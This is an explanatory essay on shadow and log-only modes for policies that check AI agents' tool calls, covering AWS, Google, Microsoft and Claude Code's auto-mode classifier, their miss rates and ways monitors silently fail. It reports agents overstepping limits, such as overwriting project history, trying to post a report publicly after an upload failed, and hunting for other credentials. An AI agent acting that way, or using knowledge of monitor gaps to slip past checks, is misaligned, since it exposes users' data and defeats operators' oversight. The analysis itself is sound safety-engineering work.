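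WildChat's conversations are old and short. About two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages. For the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Outsiders would need a public collection of long tasks that use tools, and a developer willing to check the resulting estimates against its private data.

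## Safety policies on the actions of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

An agent can delete a database before it sends the user a message, so a classifier that reads only the conversation may act too late. Developers have therefore begun to check an agent's tool calls before the calls run. AWS and Google let customers log the results of these checks without enforcing them. But an agent's next action depends on the outcome of its last one, so this log is harder to interpret than a log of separate web requests.

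### How a policy checks a tool call

An agent works in a loop. It sends a language model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model proposes a tool call. The agent runs the call, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the model has what it needs. Google Cloud offers a service called semantic governance that adds a check to the loop:

1. A gateway between the agent and the model intercepts the proposed tool call.
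2. The gateway sends the call, the conversation so far and the company's rules, written in plain English, to a policy engine.
3. The engine uses a language model to judge whether the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the rules.
4. If the call passes, the gateway forwards it to the agent, which runs it. Otherwise, the gateway removes the call from the model's response and gives the agent a reason.

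In Google's example, a company forbids automatic refunds above $75, and a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order. The engine rejects the refund call. It would also reject a call to send an email if the user had only asked for a calendar summary.

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. In Microsoft's example, an agent may post a meeting summary to a Slack chat, but not after it has read a confidential document. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for these checks, therefore passes the policy a record of the session along with the proposed tool call. The policy can allow the call, warn about it, deny it or send it to a person. The program that runs the agent then applies the verdict, so a developer could build a shadow mode by recording the verdict and running the tool anyway.

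Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In its "auto mode", a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing those inside the project, and the classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations, which might make a bad action seem justified, and the results of earlier tool calls, where attackers can hide instructions.

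### Log-only settings

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a gateway and a policy engine. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the engine allows a call only if at least one policy set to ACTIVE permits it and no ACTIVE policy forbids it. The engine also evaluates policies set to LOG_ONLY and records the results, but these don't affect its decision.

AWS also uses the name LOG_ONLY for a setting that covers the whole engine. When the engine is in LOG_ONLY, the gateway ignores all of the engine's decisions, including those based on ACTIVE policies. An operator who switches the engine to LOG_ONLY to test one new rule will also stop enforcing every other rule in it.

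Other providers' settings also differ in how much they suspend.

| Setting | What it covers | What happens to a call that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, policy in LOG_ONLY | One policy | It runs, unless an ACTIVE policy stops it |
| AWS, engine in LOG_ONLY | Every policy in the engine | It runs |
| Google Cloud, semantic policies in DRY_RUN | All the plain-English rules and the check on the user's intent | It runs, and the engine logs its verdict and reasons |
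| Google Cloud, gateway in "Audit-only" | Access permissions | It runs, and the gateway writes an audit log |
| Microsoft Foundry, agents | No log-only setting | Foundry blocks it |

Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes DRY_RUN as a setting on the link between the gateway and the policy engine, so it applies to all the semantic policies at once. Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* covers the separate setting for access permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, customers should compile a "would have been blocked" report from the logs before enforcing either kind of rule.

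In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, customers can set a model's guardrails to either "annotate" a problem or "annotate and block" it. As of June 2026, Microsoft offered only the blocking option for agents, and it was still in preview.

The two main counts AWS reports for a LOG_ONLY policy are how many calls it matched and how many decisions it would have changed. The second is more useful because an ACTIVE policy may already block some of the matching calls. AWS calls it the key signal for promoting a policy and says that a sustained zero means the policy won't block current traffic.

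That zero depends on the other policies staying the same, because the engine tests each LOG_ONLY policy together with the ACTIVE policies but not with other LOG_ONLY policies. Suppose no policy permits refunds, so the engine denies them all. An operator adds two LOG_ONLY policies, one permitting refunds and one forbidding refunds above $75. The log will show that the ban changes no decisions, since the engine already denies large refunds. Once the operator makes the policy permitting refunds ACTIVE, the ban would change the outcome for refunds above $75, so its earlier zero is out of date.

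An empty log may also mean that the engine checked nothing. Google's engine can't handle streamed responses, and it gives no verdict if the gateway's settings omit the address the agent uses to reach its model. AWS counts incomplete evaluations separately. Operators should find out how many calls the engine evaluated before treating an absence of flags as good news.

### Counting only the first flag

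Suppose a company's agent prepares a monthly sales report for a business partner while a new policy runs in shadow mode.

| Step | Agent's action | Shadow decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the sales records | Allow |
| 2 | Writes the report | Allow |
| 3 | Uploads the report to a public file-sharing site | Block |
| 4 | Opens the file to anyone who has the link | Block |
| 5 | Emails the link to the partner | Block |

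The log contains three flags, but enforcing the policy would not have blocked the same three actions. If the policy had stopped the upload in step 3, steps 4 and 5 could not have happened, because there would have been no file to open and no link to email. The agent might have asked the user what to do, attached the report to an email or tried another site. The policy might then have flagged nothing more, or as many as ten further attempts.

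The flag at step 3 is easy to interpret because the policy would have allowed steps 1 and 2. Under enforcement, the agent would have reached step 3 in the same way and been blocked there. The rest of the log records a task that enforcement would have changed.

An operator should therefore count tasks with at least one flag. If 100 of 1,000 tasks contain 260 flags between them, enforcement would have interrupted 100 tasks, or 10%, but would not necessarily have blocked 260 actions. The operator can also review the first flag in each of those tasks to estimate how many interruptions would have been wrong.

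The later flags are still useful because a reviewer can judge whether the policy was right about each action, and they may reveal damage that needs repair. But their number is a poor guide to what would happen under enforcement. Similarly, one missing permission in SELinux's permissive mode can lead to a string of logged denials. Rules that depend on the agent's history make the count even less reliable, because once an agent has read a confidential document in shadow mode, such a rule might flag every message it sends for the rest of the task.

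Even the first flag is reliable only if the agent would have behaved the same way up to that point under enforcement. The agent may behave differently if the operator tells it about the new rules when enforcement begins, or if an enforced check is slow enough to make a tool call time out. The agent's task also has to be separate from other agents' tasks. If one agent uploads a file that enforcement would have blocked, and a second agent uses it, enforcement would have changed the second agent's task before its own first flag. When agents share files or memory, the operator should look for the first flag in the whole group's work.

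### Small error rates in long tasks

Anthropic's classifier first uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions, then reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted (which Anthropic calls "overeager"), and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

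| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false blocks, but misses roughly tripled on the artificial leaks and more than doubled on the real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code does not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

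The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

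Error rates can be very different on other work. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, auto mode blocked 19.8% of harmless actions and missed 81.0% of harmful ones in a test on 128 invented server-maintenance scenarios.

Even a rate of 0.4% becomes noticeable when an agent takes many actions. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the share of 40-action tasks with at least one is:

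```
1 − (1 − 0.004)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.148, or about 15%
```

| Checked actions in the task | Tasks with at least one false block |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 40 | 15% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 55% |

The policy would need a false-block rate of about 0.025% per action, one-sixteenth of Anthropic's figure, to interrupt only 1% of 40-action tasks. These calculations count only actions that reach the classifier, so a coding task that mostly reads and edits project files would be interrupted less often than its length suggests.

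False blocks probably aren't independent, since an agent may repeat the same harmless but suspicious-looking command throughout a task. If 0.4% of actions are falsely blocked, 40-action tasks will average 0.16 false blocks each. If those blocks always came in groups of four, only 4% of tasks would have any. An operator with a shadow log can find the share of tasks affected without assuming how false blocks cluster, by reviewing the first flag in each task.

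Figures from real use are still scarce. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a denial since mid-May 2026. It calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the denial rate alone can't support that claim, because mistaken denials could produce the same figure. If auto mode wrongly denied 0.4% of actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a denial.

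### What the agent does after a block

A false block may delay a task by a few seconds or make it fail, depending on whether the agent stops, asks the user or tries another way. A shadow log can't show how the agent would respond, because the agent never receives a refusal, just as the customer never does in a shadow test of a fraud model.

An agent's reaction to a refusal also depends on what the refusal contains. In Claude Code, Claude receives the reason for a denial and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user, or ends the session if it is running without a user to ask. Google's gateway returns a reason that the agent can pass on to the user. Two systems with identical shadow logs could behave very differently under enforcement because their refusals differ.

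Anthropic says that after a denial, Claude usually finds a safer way on its own or asks the user, but doesn't say how often each happens. Its incident records show that an agent can also respond to an obstacle by trying something riskier. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. In another case, an agent that couldn't log in began searching for other credentials. Ordinary errors caused both incidents, but a policy's block may similarly lead an agent to try an action that the policy doesn't cover.

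A shadow trial also can't predict how often agents would reach Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row, at which point a person is brought in. If false blocks were independent, the chance that any three consecutive actions would all be falsely blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. Nearly all such cases must therefore come from agents that keep attempting similar actions after a refusal, which can't happen in shadow mode because no actions are blocked.

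To learn how agents react to being blocked, operators have to block some of their actions. They can do this in a test environment with simulated tool results, or through a canary release that assigns whole tasks, not single actions, to the new policy. With 2,000 tasks of 40 actions each, a 5% canary would include 100 tasks and about 15 false interruptions. Reviewers could read all 15, but a sample this small could easily miss a dangerous reaction that follows one block in 100.

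### Promotion criteria fixed in advance

The people who decide whether to promote a policy have often built it and want it to succeed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to limit this bias by writing down the promotion criteria before reading the shadow data.

Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of language-model agents that writes daily digests and analyses. Some of its worst failures looked like good work. In one case, the system turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". Wu built an observer that checks the output for such failures once a day. It uses five fixed rules, and if one fires, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. In enforcing mode, the observer's findings lower quality scores and alert a person. It never blocks a tool call, so the study is about how to promote a policy and can't show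 how agents react to one.

Wu set three conditions for promotion:

- No recurring false alarm remained unfixed.
- The observer had made at least one confirmed catch, or had raised no alarms during the trial.
- On days without an alarm, the observer made almost no calls to a language model, which kept its cost low.

In shadow mode, the observer's first run exposed a false alarm that would have recurred every day under enforcement. A rule against repeated filler text flagged star ratings, which about ten sources legitimately repeat. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the observer then raised no alarms during the 26-day shadow period Wu had registered.

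Wu switched the observer to enforcing mode on 25 July 2026 and planned to study 14 days of results. One day fell under an exclusion rule, and the computer was off on another. The observer raised no alarms on the remaining 12 days, so Wu reported precision as undefined rather than 100%, as the registered rules required.

Twelve days without an alarm are only weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because they are compatible with a false alarm on as many as 22% of days. Adding the 26 shadow days lowers that limit only to about 8%. A lack of alarms also doesn't show that the observer would catch a real failure. In offline tests, it caught all six known failures but missed all four of a new kind. In August, after the study had ended, Wu found that the system had invented a credibility label for a source, an error the observer had not detected.

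An observer that could never raise an alarm would also have met all three of Wu's conditions. Wu's offline tests ruled out a completely broken detector, but not a broken connection to the live system. The switch between modes did not work because the program that launched the observer never loaded the file containing the setting. Turning enforcement on would have left the observer in shadow mode. Wu discovered this while checking the switch before using it.

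After that repair, enforcement still had no effect on the first day. The system added the observer's findings too late to influence the quality scores, although its reports showed them as counted. When a policy raises no alarms, its logs look the same in shadow and enforcing mode, so the logs alone won't reveal this kind of fault. To test for it, operators can send a harmless action that the policy must flag through the live system. The system should log the action in shadow mode and refuse it after promotion.

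The study has other limits. One operator ran it on one system, without outside review. Wu built the observer and judged the results, with help from Claude, which also drafted the paper. Of 24 earlier failures, 16 had left no text the observer could have read. Wu writes that the rules for analysing the enforcing period were frozen before that period began, but dates them to 31 July, five days after the first day of enforcement. The data and code are public, so others can check the counts.

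Criteria for a policy on agents' actions should limit the share of tasks it wrongly interrupts. By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a false first flag would put that share below about 1%. A policy that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions would fail this test, because it would wrongly interrupt about 44 of 300 tasks with 40 actions each. The criteria should also require separate tests showing that the policy catches harmful actions, because AWS's "sustained zero" can't show this. A deadline for promoting, revising or dropping the policy would help keep it from staying in log-only mode for years, as many CSP and DMARC policies have.

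### The harm allowed during a trial

If a policy in shadow mode correctly flags an agent that is about to delete customer records, the agent still deletes them. Critics can reasonably ask why a company would choose only to record the deletion when its policy could block it.

Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 checked tool calls a day, and one in 100,000 causes serious, irreversible damage. A two-week shadow-mode trial would let through about seven harmful calls. If the policy had the error rates that Anthropic first published, enforcing it from the start would have stopped about six of them, but would also have blocked about 2,800 harmless calls. If each false block leads to one retry and each harmful call destroys a database, the company should enforce the policy at once. Shadow mode is easier to defend if the harm is minor or the false blocks would halt urgent work.

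Supporters can reply that any harm during a shadow trial would also have happened without the new policy. This is a good argument when the agent is already in use and the existing policies stay in force, as they do when AWS customers put a single policy in LOG_ONLY. It is weaker for a new agent with no enforced policies, because the company could delay the release until some are enforced.

Operators can also enforce rules on irreversible actions immediately and keep only the rest in shadow mode. Claude Code's classifier has "hard denies" that it is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside. If only two of an agent's 40 actions in a task fall under such rules, a 0.4% false-block rate would interrupt fewer than 1% of tasks. The false-block rate for these actions may be higher, since they tend to look dangerous even when legitimate.

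Irreversible actions are hard to recognise. Anthropic lists cases in which an agent deletes a shared resource that it mistook for a test copy, and so affects other people. A series of steps that each look reversible can also cause damage.

Another option is to ask a person before a risky action runs, but people approve most requests. Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission prompts, and in a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers did worse as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result.

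Approval probably works better when requests are rare. If Claude Code asked about every harmless action its fast filter flags, a user would see about 3.4 unnecessary prompts in a 40-action task. After the reasoning stage, the figure is 0.16, or about one prompt every six tasks. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look more closely at larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

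The safest use of shadow mode is to test a looser rule while the strict one stays in force. An AWS customer could keep blocking all refunds and add a LOG_ONLY policy that permits those under $75. The company could then use the log to count the refunds the new policy would allow, without paying any of them. Only the first disagreement between the policies in each task is easy to interpret, because the strict rule's block changes what happens next. The company also can't tell from the log whether the newly allowed refunds would have been fraudulent, so it would need to review them or let a few through. Because the strict rule stays in force until the trial ends, customers with legitimate claims have to wait for a person to handle them.
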